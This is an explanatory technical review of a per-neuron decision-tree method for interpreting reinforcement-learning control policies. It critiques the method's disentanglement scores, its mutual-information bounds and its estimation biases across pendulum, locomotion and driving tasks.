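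The procedure starts with rollouts of a trained policy, which supply the state $s_t$ and the response $z_t^i$ of each neuron $i$ at every time step $t$. For each neuron, the evaluator trains a regression tree to predict the response from the state. The fitting program begins with all the time steps in one group, divides them with a threshold on one state variable, such as θ̇ ≤ 0.44, and then divides each part again. At each split it picks the variable and threshold that most reduce the squared prediction error. If $n_L$ time steps go left and $n_R$ go right, with average responses $\bar z_L$ and $\bar z_R$, the total squared error falls by

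$$\frac{n_L\,n_R}{n_L+n_R}\,(\bar z_L-\bar z_R)^2.$$

A good split therefore separates two large groups in which the neuron responds differently. The choice of split does not depend on whether the robot also acts differently in the two groups.

Splitting stops at a leaf, where the tree predicts the average response of the time steps that reached it. The sequence of tests from the root to a leaf is a decision path. Joining these tests with "and" gives a rule about the state, which Wang and colleagues call a logic program.

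An evaluator who has the state can now name the rule that applies at any time step. A deployed robot may not have access to the state, so the method includes a second tree that predicts which path the state is on from a neuron's response. Since its input is a single number, this classifier divides the range of responses into intervals and assigns a path to each.

That works only if different paths produce different responses. Suppose a neuron averages 0.60 on one path and 0.55 on another, with a spread of 0.2 around each average. A response of 0.58 is about equally likely on either path, so the classifier will pick the more common one. An earlier version of the work, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), justified the step by a one-to-one correspondence between responses and paths. The correspondence holds for the tree's predictions,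 as long as no two leaves have the same average, but the actual responses overlap.

The last step pools the paths from all the neurons into one set of factors. Each path can serve as a binary variable that is on whenever the state satisfies its rule. This step doesn't need the classifier, because the trees define the paths in terms of the state.

### The rules for one pendulum neuron

The most detailed published example comes from a neural circuit policy (NCP), a sparsely connected recurrent network in which differential equations govern how each neuron's value changes. For the pendulum it has three sensory neurons, ten interneurons, four command neurons and one motor neuron. Wang and colleagues fitted trees to the command neurons. The tree for command neuron 3 has five paths, with angles in radians and zero meaning upright:

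| Path | Rule | What the rod is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ̇ ≤ −0.33 | Turning anticlockwise, at any angle |
| 1 | −0.33 < θ̇ ≤ 0.44 | Almost still, at any angle |
| 2 | θ̇ > 0.44 and θ ≤ −1.31 | Turning clockwise and rising, at least 75° short of upright |
| 3 | θ̇ > 0.44 and −1.31 < θ ≤ 1.44 | Turning clockwise through the upper part of the circle |
| 4 | θ̇ > 0.44 and θ > 1.44 | Turning clockwise and falling, more than 82° past upright |

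The test at the root is θ̇ ≤ 0.44. A rod with θ = −2.5 and θ̇ = 1 fails it, passes the next test (θ ≤ −1.31), and ends on path 2.

Wang and colleagues interpret these paths as fine-grained strategies for swinging clockwise at the bottom and for steadying the rod near the top. The rules divide clockwise motion more finely than anticlockwise motion, but they only give conditions on the state, not the neuron's response or the torque. Calling path 2 "building up swing" requires checking what the motor does in those states, which also depends on other neurons.

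The boundary between paths 4 and 2 is partly an artefact of how the angle is written. At the bottom of the circle, θ jumps from π to −π, so a rod turning clockwise through the lowest point moves from path 4 to path 2 even though its physical state has barely changed. The policy receives cos θ and sin θ, which don't jump, so its response should hardly change either. If the tree could split on cos θ, a single threshold would keep the bottom of the circle in one branch.

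### What the settings decide

Wang and colleagues limited every tree to a depth of 3, which allows at most eight paths per neuron and three tests per path. Each leaf had to contain at least 10% of the time steps. Unless a single path covers every time step, this minimum keeps each on/off factor's entropy at 0.469 bits or more, which avoids dividing by a tiny number when computing the mutual information gap. It also prevents rare behaviours from having their own path. If a robot spends 2% of its time recovering from slips, the tree has to group those steps with steps from other behaviours.

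This matters for a prominent example in the locomotion task, which uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. Wang and colleagues describe two branches of an NCP neuron as failure modes, one for touching down too early and one for flipping forward. They give the average reward one to four steps after each branch becomes active, and after all other time steps. The overall average should be nearly the same at every delay, so these figures reveal how common each branch is. For early touchdown, with $p$ as its share of time steps,

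$$5.405\,p + 6.235\,(1-p) \approx 6.730\,p + 5.813\,(1-p),$$

where the left side is one step later and the right side is four steps later. This gives $p \approx 0.24$, and the other two delays agree. The same calculation gives 0.38 for the forward flip. Conditions that hold for 24% and 38% of a run are more likely to be ordinary phases of the stride than failures, although real failures may be among them.

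Pruning removes splits that improve the prediction too little. Wang and colleagues set the pruning value to 0.003 for the pendulum and driving tasks and 0.001 for locomotion. A lower value keeps more paths. In scikit-learn, which they used, this value is the minimum reduction in mean squared error per extra leaf, so its effect depends on the scale of the responses. For a neuron whose responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.003 is about 1% of the variance. For one with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 30%, and most splits would disappear. Unless the evaluator rescales the responses first, a neuron can have few paths just because its responses vary little.

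The 100 rollouts per policy lasted up to 100 steps in driving, as on the pendulum, and up to 1,000 in locomotion. More rollouts from the same starting conditions would make the thresholds more stable but wouldn't allow finer paths, because the minimum leaf size is a percentage. More varied starting conditions could change the paths. The reverse classifiers also had a depth of 3, but their minimum leaf size was 1% and their pruning value was 0.01.

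Pooling gives each network its own list of factors. Besides the NCP, Wang and colleagues tested a fully connected network without memory (FC) and four recurrent networks: a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a long short-term memory network (LSTM), and two continuous-time networks, ODE-RNN and CfC. The published pendulum rules contain 14 paths for the CfC, 15 for the NCP and 24 for the GRU. The locomotion rules contain 39 for the NCP and 64 for the FC network. Some factors are near-duplicates. In locomotion, the trees for two NCP neurons split the angle of the back foot at −0.05 and −0.04, and together they contribute four factors that carry almost the same information.

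Some printed rules consist only of the word "conflict", which marks contradictory tests. The tests leading to a leaf of a fitted tree cannot contradict each other, because at least 10% of the time steps reached that leaf. Rounding is the likely cause, since one driving rule pairs κ ≤ 0.00 with κ > 0.00, where κ is the curvature of the road. One CfC pendulum neuron has two "conflict" entries between the rules θ ≤ −0.03 and θ > −0.03. If rounding explains them, these two leaves hold at least a fifth of all time steps within a band 0.01 radians wide, which is probably where the policy holds the rod still. The printed rules would then omit the policy's most important behavior. Printing more decimal places would fix this.

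### The variables that rules can use

A tree can only test the variables it receives. Wang and colleagues supplied two for the pendulum, 17 positions, angles and velocities for HalfCheetah, and six for driving: speed, heading, sideways and lengthwise deviation, heading error relative to the lane, and road curvature. Each test compares one variable with one threshold, so each path covers a box-shaped region of the state space.

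A neuron that tracked the pendulum's energy would be hard to describe with a small tree that splits on θ and θ̇. Lines of equal energy are curved in the plane of these two variables, and a tree with eight leaves can only approximate them with a few coarse steps. If energy were added to the list of variables, the tree would need only a few thresholds on it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), adding a hand-made variable for how urgently a balancing pole needs correction gave the tree diagonal boundaries in the plane of angle and velocity. Such additions make the pseudo-factors clearer, but also make them depend on the evaluator's theory of the task.

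The trees also lose the effects of memory, which five of the six architectures have. A tree fitted to the current state averages over the histories that can lead to that state and treats their effects as noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cover a single time step, and suggest extending them with temporal logic or trees that can handle time. Temporal logic could express a rule such as "the foot has been down since the last stumble". A simpler option is to add the states from a few earlier steps to the tree's inputs. With 17 variables and four earlier steps, each split would have 85 candidate variables, which makes chance matches more likely and the rules harder to read.

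In the driving task, the policy sees a camera image, but none of the six variables describes shadows, lane markings or the sky. If a neuron responds to a shadow that usually lies across one bend, its tree will probably split on curvature and give a neat but wrong explanation. If it responds to something unrelated to all six variables, the tree may not split at all. In the published driving results, one GRU neuron and one LSTM neuron have no rule. Such a neuron may be almost constant or may respond to something outside the six variables, and checking how much its response varies would distinguish these cases. For neurons that do have rules, the share of variance that the tree explains on new rollouts would show how much of the response the rules miss.

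Another option is to learn the variables from the image, as *ConceptTree* (2026) does for robot manipulation with a tree whose tests refer to learned concepts. This approach depends on people being able to check what the learned variables mean. In *ReShap* (2026), the trees for a simulated moon lander test position, velocity, angle and leg contact, and are easy to read. Its trees for Atari games test 16 features from an image network, labelled $F_1$ to $F_{16}$, and readers can't interpret a threshold on $F_7$ until someone works out what $F_7$ represents.

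### How well responses identify the rules

Decision path accuracy measures how well the reverse classifiers work. For each neuron and time step, the classifier infers a decision path from the neuron's response, and the score is the share of tests on that path that the true state passes. These scores are then averaged. If the classifier infers path 3 for the pendulum neuron when θ̇ = 1 and θ = 2, two of the three tests hold, so the score for that step is 0.67. Logic conflict measures how often the inferred rules of different neurons contradict one another, as when one requires a variable to be at most 3 and another at least 4.

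| Network | Pendulum: accuracy | Pendulum: conflict | Locomotion: accuracy | Locomotion: conflict | Driving: accuracy | Driving: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| GRU | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| LSTM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| CfC | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
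| NCP | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Wang and colleagues don't give a baseline for the accuracies. An obvious one is to ignore the neuron and predict the same path through the tree at every time step. If that path starts at the root and always takes the branch whose test is true for at least half of all time steps, the baseline scores at least 0.5. The locomotion and driving results are at most slightly better than this baseline, and all the pendulum results are worse.

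Such poor results would be odd for trained classifiers, so the code may not calculate the score as the definition suggests. The printed formula checks whether the state is less than or equal to the threshold at every node, even where the path takes the "greater than" branch. Taken literally, it would give a perfect classifier 0 on path 4 of the pendulum neuron, and 0.47 for the whole neuron if the five paths were equally common. Alternatively, the code may count only paths that are correct in full. Always naming one of five equally common paths would then score 0.20, and the pendulum results would look modest instead of poor. The published numbers don't show which calculation the code uses, so they are weak evidence that the rules can be trusted when the state is unavailable.

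Evaluators should report this measure alongside the scores of the best constant path and of a classifier trained on responses shuffled across time steps. They should compute all three on held-out rollouts. The published formula averages over the training rollouts, though the resulting bias is probably minor with trees this small.

A logic conflict means that a classifier has inferred at least one wrong path, unless rounding the thresholds created the conflict. Every neuron's true path is by definition true of the current state, and statements that are all true of one state can't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may have made an error or that the policy may have failed to learn compatible strategies, but incompatible strategies can't produce a conflict on their own.

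A network with little conflict can still make many errors. The CfC has the lowest conflict on the pendulum, at 0.16, but its accuracy is only 0.25. Wang and colleagues attribute its low conflict to paths that overlap heavily across neurons. Rules about different variables can't conflict, which may partly explain why the rates are lower in locomotion, which has 17 variables. The FC network's conflict rate in driving, 0.1354, is identical to its published mutual information gap for that task, so one of the two may be a copying error.

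### The argument from symmetry

The appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper gives a theoretical reason to look for disentangled behaviours in neurons. It begins with the idea of simplifying a task without changing how it works. Let $P(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $Q$ map each state to a simpler, abstract one. The simplification is valid if acting and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then acting,

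$$Q(P(s,a)) = \hat P(Q(s),\hat a),$$

where hats mark the abstract versions, and if the rewards also match. The pendulum has an example. Reversing the signs of the angle, velocity and torque turns any swing into its mirror image with the same reward, so an abstract version can treat the two as one situation.

Wang and colleagues then use a definition of disentanglement based on symmetry groups. A symmetry group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all the ways of shifting an object. If the transformations of the world divide into independent subgroups, such as changes of position and changes of colour, a representation is disentangled when each part of it changes under only one subgroup. Wang and colleagues treat a step of the robot's motion as such a transformation and connect three levels: the abstract task, the full state and the neuron responses. They want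 the factors to come from the abstract task because the full state contains no information about the goal. A suitable factor might be the robot's position relative to a target object.

This is a sensible reason to prefer task-related factors over raw state variables, but it doesn't show that tree paths are those factors. The algorithm never uses the next state or the reward, so the paths need not be consistent with either. For example, the rules for the pendulum neuron divide clockwise motion into three regions and put most anticlockwise motion into one, although each clockwise swing has an anticlockwise mirror image that the abstract task can treat as the same. A path is also a region of states, whereas the definition concerns transformations.

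The connection between the levels also has weak points. Transformations in a group must be reversible, but a weak motor generally can't undo one step of a swing with a single action. Wang and colleagues note that not every action is a symmetry, and that the map from the abstract task back to the full state may not exist because $Q$ can merge many states into one. They reply that they don't need to know exactly how the transformations carry over. That is reasonable for a motivation, which is all they claim to offer in the appendix, but a proof would need that map.

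### A trial on a transformer

The networks above all have few neurons to interpret. To test the method on a larger model, Wang and colleagues applied it to a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions from past states, actions and returns. They used an existing model that earns a reward of about 10,000 on HalfCheetah, compared with about 3,500 to 5,800 for the compact networks. They analyzed the 128 numbers in its last hidden layer that feed the action prediction. The scores, including a mutual information gap of 0.17, were in or near the compact networks' range. One extracted rule applies when the front tip of the body is dropping quickly and the angle of the back shin is below −0.256.

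Each neuron's tree has up to eight paths, so 128 neurons can produce 1,024 factors, far more than a person can review. Wang and colleagues therefore tried building the factors from principal components, which are weighted sums of the neurons, with weights chosen to capture as much variance as possible. The first three components explained 56% of the variance, and ten explained 82%. With one tree of depth 3 per component, ten components produce at most 80 paths. The team used the components only to build the factors and still interpreted all 128 neurons.

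They left open whether the reduced factors contain as much information as the originals, and how much the result depends on the reduction method and its settings. The remaining 18% of the variance could include small signals that strongly affect the action. Principal components also ignore which neurons follow which behaviours. If two neurons follow separate behaviours and vary equally, their sum and difference are as valid as components as the neurons themselves. Trees fitted to the sum and difference would define mixed factors, and the two neurons would then look entangled even though each follows a single behaviour.

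### Trees that imitate the whole policy

Most work on trees for control uses them to reproduce actions. A well-known method, VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), builds on an imitation algorithm called DAgger, and so does *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). With DAgger, the evaluator fits a tree to the policy's actions, lets the tree control the robot, records what the policy would have done in the resulting states, and refits the tree with the added data. The repetition is necessary because a small mistake by the tree can take the robot into states that the original policy never visited.

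An evaluator can test an imitating tree the same way as an automaton, by running it in place of the policy. A tree for a single neuron can't control anything, so it has no equivalent test. But an imitating tree may produce the right actions using rules unrelated to how the network computes them, and it contains no information about individual neurons.

Size is a recurring problem for imitating trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes them and uses the number of leaves as a measure of interpretability. *ReShap* prints trees with a depth of three but reports fidelity and reward for the full, unpruned trees, so the printed trees may not perform as well. Per-neuron trees avoid this mismatch because the small trees that people read are also the ones that define the factors.

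Some methods change what goes into the tree or how it is trained. Liu, Sun and colleagues introduced RAMi in *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It first learns a disentangled representation of the objects in an image, then trains a tree on that representation to mimic the policy's estimates of how good each action is. The disentanglement is in the tree's inputs, whereas Wang and colleagues use trees to measure disentanglement in the policy. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) makes the tree itself the policy and trains it with gradients, as neural networks are. The tests included six control tasks, a demonstration with 14 physical robot cars and a user study. This approach leaves no separate network to explain, but it can't be used to explain an existing one.

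*Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) converts a network into an exactly equivalent tree that branches on whether each neuron is active. However, a network with one hidden layer of $d$ neurons produces $2^{d+1}-1$ sub-policies, or 2,047 for ten neurons. The branches depend on neuron activity instead of physical quantities, so they don't supply factors that a person can name.

The paths of a tree that imitates the policy could also serve as pseudo-factors. They would be less circular than per-neuron paths, because the evaluator would derive them from the policy's actions rather than from the neuron responses being scored. But they would not capture distinctions the network makes without changing its action, such as between two phases of a movement that need the same torque. Computing the scores with both kinds of path would show how much a result depends on fitting the factors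 to the neurons.

The per-neuron method seems to have had few direct successors between 2024 and 2026. *Liquid Neural Networks* (2025), a telecommunications paper, cites tree analysis of neural policies as evidence that liquid networks, which include NCPs, are more interpretable than traditional ones. But an evaluator can fit trees to any network's neurons, so supporting this claim would require comparing the resulting rules across designs.

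Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) describe the most similar method in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also explain each neuron with a rule about the state, but all the rules use one shared vocabulary of conditions. For the moon lander, they divided each of six continuous variables into four intervals, placing the thresholds where the agent's estimate of its future reward changes most, and added the two leg-contact signals. They then treated each neuron as active or inactive and searched for the combination of these conditions, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matched its activity. Since the thresholds don't come from individual neurons, the vocabulary can't contain near-duplicates like the two foot-angle rules in the NCP. Using "or" also allows one rule to cover separate regions of the state space, which a decision path can't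 do.

Jiang and colleagues scored each match by dividing the number of states in which the neuron is active and the rule is true by the number in which at least one of these holds. One neuron scored 0.984 with the simple rule "both legs are touching the ground". Another scored 0.999 with a long rule that covers high altitude, fast sideways motion and several other conditions. The second score is harder to judge, because a rule that is always true scores exactly the share of states in which the neuron is active. Jiang and colleagues excluded neurons active in fewer than 5% of states but set no upper limit, so a neuron that is almost always active would match almost any sufficiently broad rule. They also found that wider networks earned similar rewards but matched the rules less well, which suggests that explaining neurons one at a time gets harder as networks grow, even when the task stays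 the same.

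## Computing the scores on pseudo-factors

An evaluator can score the network on the decision paths from the trees. Wang and colleagues use a new score, neuron-response variance, and adapt the mutual information gap and modularity to paths. In the formulas below, a network has $n$ neurons, and $z_i$ is the response of neuron $i$. The tree for neuron $i$ has $K_i$ paths, and all the trees together have $K$. Each path $P_k$ is a yes-or-no variable.

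### Neuron-response variance

The variance score measures how much a neuron's response still varies while the state stays on one path:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{z_i}{Z_i}\;\Big|\;\text{the state is on path } k \text{ of neuron } i\right).$$

The constant $Z_i$ depends on the range of the neuron's response and puts all neurons on one scale. In practice, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into $N$ bins, divide each bin's index by $N$, and take the variance of the result. A lower variance is better. For comparison, a response spread evenly over the whole scale has a variance of about 0.083.

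The variance score is very close to the error that the tree minimises. Both average the variance within paths, but the tree's error weights each path by how common it is, while the score weights all paths equally. Suppose one path covers 90% of the time steps with a variance of 0.01, and another covers 10% with a variance of 0.05. The tree's error is 0.014 and the score is 0.03. The score therefore mainly measures how well a small tree fits each neuron. It uses only the neuron's own paths, so it can't detect when two neurons follow the same behaviour or when one neuron follows several.

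The score also ignores how much the neuron varies overall. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on one path and 0.8 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each, and the two paths are equally common. Its score is 0.01, and the tree explains 90% of its variance. A second neuron that averages 0.5 on both paths, with a standard deviation of 0.08, gets a better score of 0.0064, although the tree explains none of its variance. A constant neuron gets a perfect 0, so dead neurons can improve a network's average score.

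The choice of $Z_i$ affects how often this happens. If $Z_i$ is the range the neuron covers in the rollouts, the second neuron's small fluctuations stretch to fill the scale and its score gets worse. But then a single extreme response can squeeze all the others into a few bins, which lowers the variance again. Dividing the variance within paths by the neuron's total variance avoids both problems. If paths are weighted by frequency, this ratio is one minus the tree's $R^2$.

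### Why paths need a correction

Correlated factors lower the ordinary modularity score even when no neuron is entangled, and decision paths are correlated by construction. A tree follows only one path at a time, just as an automaton is in only one state at a time. If a tree has two equally common paths, their mutual information is one bit. If it has four equally common paths, the mutual information between any two is 0.123 bits. Paths from different trees can also be correlated.

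Wang and colleagues correct for this with a calibration term, the interaction information among a neuron's response and two paths. For each path $k$, let $i^*$ be the neuron that carries the most information about it. For every other neuron $j$, let $k_j$ be the path about which that neuron carries the most. The calibrated MIG is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(P_k)}\Big(I(z_{i^*};P_k)-\max_{j\neq i^*}\big[I(z_j;P_k)-I(z_j;P_k;P_{k_j})\big]\Big).$$

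For modularity, let $k^*$ be the path about which neuron $i$ carries the most information. The calibrated score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{k\neq k^*}\big[I(z_i;P_k)-I(z_i;P_k;P_{k^*})\big]^2}{(K-1)\,I(z_i;P_{k^*})^2}\right).$$

The square brackets in the first formula are an interpretation. The printed version has none, so it is unclear whether the maximum applies to the calibration term. The appendix treats the two terms as a single quantity, which supports this interpretation.

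### A conditional mutual information

Write $z$ for a neuron's response, $P$ for the path of interest and $Q$ for the path that the neuron follows best. The interaction information is the part of the neuron's information about $P$ that disappears once $Q$ is known:

$$I(z;P;Q) = I(z;P) - I(z;P\mid Q).$$

Subtracting it from $I(z;P)$ leaves the conditional mutual information $I(z;P\mid Q)$. For the pendulum, the corrected term therefore measures how much information a neuron adds about one path when we already know the path with which it shares the most information.

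Work outside robotics supports this approach. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) uses fruit as an example. Most banana-shaped fruit is yellow, so a unit that encodes shape perfectly has to carry some information about colour. The paper requires only that the unit carry no information about the other factors once its own factor is known. This condition covers all the other factors jointly, whereas the calibrated scores cover them one at a time, so a neuron could pass every separate check and still be informative about a combination of paths.

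Almudévar and Ortega also argue for a stricter test, minimality, which requires that a unit give no further information about the input once its own factor is known. In a policy without memory, the binned response is a function of the observation, so the test checks whether the response is constant while the factor stays the same. The variance score measures much the same thing in squared units instead of bits. Its weakness is that it does not test whether the neuron carries any information about the factor.

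Wang and colleagues don't compute the conditional information exactly. They use a lower bound, which follows from expanding the information that $z$ and $Q$ together carry about $P$ in two ways:

$$I(P;Q) + I(z;P\mid Q) \;=\; I(z;P) + I(P;Q\mid z).$$

Rearranging gives

$$I(z;P\mid Q) = I(z;P) - I(P;Q) + I(P;Q\mid z).$$

The last term can't be negative, and neither can the left side, so

$$I(z;P\mid Q) \;\geq\; \max\big(0,\; I(z;P) - I(P;Q)\big).$$

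Both scores subtract the corrected quantity, so replacing it with a lower bound can only raise them. In the MIG, lowering the second-highest value widens the gap. In modularity, the terms in the sum are never negative, so reducing them also reduces their squares. Scores computed with the bound are therefore upper limits on the exact scores.

They also can't fall below the ordinary, uncorrected scores, because the bound never exceeds $I(z;P)$. The exact correction doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the signs of the pendulum's angle and velocity are independent, and a neuron is on whenever they match. The neuron carries no information about the angle's sign by itself, but a full bit once the velocity's sign is known. Conditioning can thus expose a mixture that ordinary mutual information misses, but the bound can't.

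The reason given for the bound is that the exact term needs the distribution of $Q$ given the neuron's response, which is "normally inaccessible". That would be true on a deployed robot that can't observe its state, but evaluation rollouts contain both the response and the state at every time step, so an evaluator can usually compute the exact term. With 20 bins and two yes-or-no paths, the calculation needs counts in 80 cells, and a pendulum policy provides up to 10,000 time steps.

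### Three small networks

To see what the correction does in a simple case, suppose the pendulum has four equally likely states, given by the signs of its angle and velocity, and the network has two neurons.

- In network A, neuron 1 gives the sign of the angle and neuron 2 the sign of the velocity. Each tree has two paths.
- In network B, both neurons give the sign of the angle. Each tree has the same two paths.
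- In network C, neuron 1 has a different response in each of the four states, and neuron 2 is constant. The first tree has four paths. The second has one path that is always on, which the evaluator has to drop because its entropy is zero.

The scores in this table were newly derived from the printed formulas and are not Wang and colleagues' results. The exact correction and the lower bound give the same values in all three networks.

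| Network | Ordinary MIG | Calibrated MIG | Ordinary modularity | Calibrated modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one neuron per sign | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| B: both neurons give the angle's sign | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: one neuron gives everything | 1 | 1 | 0 for neuron 1 | 0.28 for neuron 1 |

The correction was designed for the case in Network A. Neuron 1 carries 1 bit about "angle negative", 1 bit about "angle positive", and nothing about the two velocity paths. Its ordinary modularity is $1 - 1/3$, or 0.67, because the formula counts the two angle paths as separate factors. Given "angle negative", the neuron carries no further information about "angle positive", so its calibrated modularity is 1.

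The calibrated MIG fails on network B. Both neurons carry 1 bit about the path "angle negative", so the ordinary gap is zero. But the path that the runner-up matches best is "angle negative" itself, or its negation. Conditioning on either one leaves no information to subtract, so the calibrated gap is the full 1 bit. The same thing happens whenever the runner-up's best match is the path the evaluator is scoring, so the correction ignores the neurons that duplicate the leading neuron most directly.

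This result would be acceptable under Almudévar and Ortega's definition, which replaces compactness with the requirement that the other units add no information about a factor once the chosen unit is known. An exact copy of the chosen unit meets this requirement. However, Wang and colleagues argue that one reason policies are hard to interpret is that several neurons share one behaviour, and a high calibrated MIG doesn't rule out such sharing.

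Released code may treat this case differently from the printed formula, for instance by skipping the correction when $k_j = k$. Running network B through the code would show whether it does. Reporting the ordinary MIG next to the calibrated one also helps to distinguish duplication from moderate correlation. If two neurons each copy a separate behaviour, and the two behaviours agree on 90% of time steps, the calibrated MIG is 1 and the ordinary MIG is 0.47. In network B, the ordinary MIG is 0.

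The modularity score also has a gap. Network B gets a perfect calibrated modularity even though neither neuron carries any information about velocity. The list has no velocity path because it contains only the paths that the trees extracted from the neurons.

In network C, each path is on a quarter of the time and has an entropy of 0.811 bits, all of which neuron 1 carries. Conditioning on one path leaves 0.689 bits about each of the others, so the calibrated modularity is $1-(0.689/0.811)^2$, or 0.28. That low score seems right for neuron 1, which mixes angle and velocity, but a neuron that distinguished four equally common ranges of angle alone would also score 0.28. Its tree would also have four equally common paths, with the same probabilities, and the formula uses only how often paths occur together with responses, regardless of which variables appear in the rules.

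The score is low because it conditions on only one path when the tree has several. With two equally common paths, that one path determines the other, so the correction is complete. A neuron that perfectly encodes three equally common paths gets 0.47 if there are no other factors, and one that encodes eight gets 0.09. A neuron that encodes finer detail therefore scores lower even if it follows a single quantity. Treating each tree as one factor with several values would remove this penalty, but it would also make every neuron look pure for its own tree, including the mixed neuron in network C.

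The constant neuron's modularity is zero divided by zero, so the evaluator has to choose how to treat it. Network C averages 0.28 if the evaluator leaves the neuron out, 0.64 if they count it as 1, and 0.14 if they count it as 0. The same problem arises for some of the driving neurons, whose trees never split, so any published result should state how it treats such neurons.

### What noise does to the lower bound

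The lower bound matches the exact correction in these networks because the responses are noiseless, but it can be far off when responses are noisy. For example, if neuron 1 of network C gave the correct one of its four responses only half the time and each wrong one a sixth of the time, and its tree still found the four paths, the neuron would carry just 0.074 bits about each path.

The exact conditional information about a second path is 0.071 bits, nearly as much as about the first, so the exact calibrated modularity is 0.08. The bound subtracts the 0.123 bits that any two paths share, and the result is negative, so it is set to zero. Adding noise to this thoroughly mixed neuron therefore raises the modularity computed with the bound from 0.28 to 1, the maximum.

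Real neurons fall between these extremes, and it is hard to say how much the bound inflated the published scores. On the pendulum, most of the networks have about five paths per neuron and 20 in total. A neuron that perfectly encoded five equally common paths, and carried no information about the other 15, would have a calibrated modularity of 0.83. All six networks score above 0.90. Noise combined with the lower bound could explain the higher scores, but so could paths that are not equally common. Computing the exact term would show which explanation is right. The MIG is a partial check on this inflation, since the noisy neuron's MIG is only 0.09.

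### Bins and small samples

These formulas all assume known probabilities, but an evaluator has to estimate them by counting time steps in bins. The implementation notes from Wang and colleagues give the tree settings but not the number of bins. With too few bins, responses that belong to different paths fall into the same bin, and the estimate misses real information.

Too many bins cause the opposite error, an overestimate. In a small sample, each bin will by chance contain slightly more or fewer of a path's time steps than expected, and these differences add to the estimated information. The errors don't average out to zero because this estimate can't be negative. If every time step has its own bin, the response identifies the path exactly, and even a random neuron appears to carry all the information about the path.

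For a neuron and a path that are unrelated, a standard approximation to the average overestimate, in bits, is

$$\frac{(B-1)(M-1)}{2\,T\ln 2},$$

where $B$ is the number of bins, $M$ is the number of values the factor can take, and $T$ is the number of independent time steps. For 20 bins, a yes-or-no path and 10,000 independent steps, this is 0.001 bits, which is negligible. But the steps in a rollout are far from independent. Once the pendulum is upright, it stays there, and a hundred nearly identical time steps say little more than one. If the 10,000 steps were worth only 100 independent ones, the overestimate would be 0.14 bits. The exact conditional term needs separate counts for each value of the second path, which can roughly double the error.

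The effect on a score depends on whether the errors cancel. In the ordinary MIG, the leader and the runner-up have similar overestimates, so the gap changes little, although choosing the runner-up as the largest of many candidates lowers it somewhat. In the calibrated MIG, the lower bound often sets the runner-up to zero, so nothing cancels the leader's overestimate and it raises the score. With 1,000 independent steps, that overestimate would be 0.014 bits. A path that is on 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so after dividing by the entropy, the overestimate adds about 0.03 to that path's gap. For modularity, the overestimate usually makes neurons look informative about unrelated paths, which lowers the score slightly.

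Several remedies take little computation. The evaluator can recompute the mutual information after shifting each neuron's responses by a random number of time steps, or after pairing them with the paths from a different rollout at a random offset. The average over many such shifts estimates the information that appears by chance, which can then be subtracted. This is better than shuffling individual time steps, which underestimates the error because it destroys the similarity between neighbouring steps. Repeating the calculation with half and a quarter of the rollouts shows whether the estimate is still falling as data accumulate. Error bars should be computed by resampling whole rollouts.

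Another option is to replace simple counting with the estimator that Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2022) developed for finite samples, with this kind of use in mind, in *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*. Whichever estimator the evaluator chooses, every network in a comparison should have the same bins and a similar amount of data, so that they share part of the error.

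### The 2023 comparison of architectures

Wang and colleagues (2023) computed the three scores for the six architectures introduced earlier. The results cover 4 neurons per network on the pendulum, 10 on HalfCheetah and 8 in driving. Brackets in the first two tables show the spread over five training runs. For the pendulum, the last column shows the average reward. Less negative is better, and training stopped early if the average reached −500.

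| Pendulum | Variance (lower is better) | Calibrated MIG | Calibrated modularity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.0242 (0.005) | 0.301 (0.025) | 0.9412 (0.014) | −489 (11) |
| GRU | 0.0329 (0.004) | 0.276 (0.062) | 0.9096 (0.022) | −560 (114) |
| LSTM | 0.0216 (0.003) | 0.230 (0.024) | 0.9355 (0.008) | −468 (25) |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0287 (0.007) | 0.306 (0.041) | 0.9376 (0.017) | −534 (122) |
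| CfC | 0.0272 (0.004) | 0.289 (0.111) | 0.9067 (0.039) | −489 (8) |
| NCP | 0.0240 (0.008) | 0.365 (0.052) | 0.9551 (0.019) | −557 (117) |

Wang and colleagues describe the neural circuit policy (NCP) as the best on disentanglement in this task. It has the highest MIG and modularity, but the LSTM ranks best on variance, where it has the lowest value, and worst on MIG. If the bracketed values are standard deviations, the NCP leads the ODE-RNN on MIG by about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not decisive with five runs each.

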